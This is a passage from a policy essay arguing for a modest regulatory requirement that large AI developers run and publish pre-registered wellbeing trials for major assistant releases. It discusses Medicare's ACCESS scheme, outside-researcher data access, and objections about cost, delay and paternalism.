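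Under the US payment scheme ACCESS, Medicare, the public health insurer mainly for older Americans, pays care organisations in full only if their patients reach health targets. For mental health, these involve the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression, the GAD-7 questionnaire for anxiety, and a question about how much patients think they have changed, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* explains. The scheme covers patient treatment, so it doesn't affect the release of a general-purpose assistant. If companies that offer AI therapy come to depend on PHQ-9 scores for their income, the scheme may be an early place to look for training towards the measure.

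### What developers and outside researchers do

As of late 2026, apparently no law or public commitment requires developers to ask users about their wellbeing before releasing a general-purpose assistant. In August, OpenAI announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) gives its purpose as bringing psychological science into AI development and use among young people. The partnership could lead to better measurement, but it is a much looser promise than one to run a trial with a published margin.

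Independent researchers have gained some access to company data, mostly to study questions other than wellbeing. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, estimated how much time coding agents save. An Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude, the topic closest to wellbeing. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warmer.

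The Oxford results describe feelings that Claude inferred from the conversations. Nobody asked the users how they felt, during the conversation or a month later. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check Claude's judgements against the text. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, because Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Researchers running a release test would need the same freedom, and the test would also need random assignment and a questionnaire.

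### Should a regulator require the test?

If only one developer runs a good trial, it may find a harm that its competitors never look for, and then suffer for publishing it. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage and make results comparable. JCOTS draws a similar lesson from social media, where it says voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a lack of public data delayed the response. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends acting, partly through laws that require companies to assess emotional risks and report incidents, because otherwise the evidence may never appear.

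Small companies could fairly object to the cost. Paying participants $320,000 is trivial for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, but it could put a start-up out of business. A rule could apply only to developers above a certain number of users. Delay is another drawback, since nobody benefits from a better model while it is held back for two months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated device rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Developers could reduce the delay by running the trial during a gradual launch, when some users would keep the old model for a few weeks anyway.

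A regulator that blocked a model could also be accused of paternalism, because it would overrule any adults who prefer a warm, flattering assistant and accept some loneliness in return, as adults do with jobs that take them away from home. Self-report weakens this objection somewhat, because the decision would rest on users' own accounts of their lives rather than an expert's view of how they should live. But a ban based on average results could still take the product away from people it suits. Publishing the results would respect their choice better than a ban, at least for adults and when the effects are small.

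I find the worry about fixing one idea of wellbeing too early the most persuasive of these.

A legal pass mark based on loneliness would push every developer to optimize for that one score, and an assistant that helped people think for themselves would get no credit for it. Nobody has yet established a minimal important difference (MID) for AI users, or run a trial showing which questions detect the changes those users care about. A regulator that chose a scale now would probably choose one developed before AI assistants existed, and companies would then resist replacing it because they had built their tests around it.

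A modest rule could avoid most of this. It would require large developers to run a trial for major releases, state their concept and margin in advance, and publish the result. It would not set a score that the model must reach. Developers could choose their main instrument if they showed that AI users understood it, and they would add a few common questions so that outsiders could compare products. Someone competent would also need to check the work. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and it wants a review after one year of whether the reports that companies must file have been informative.
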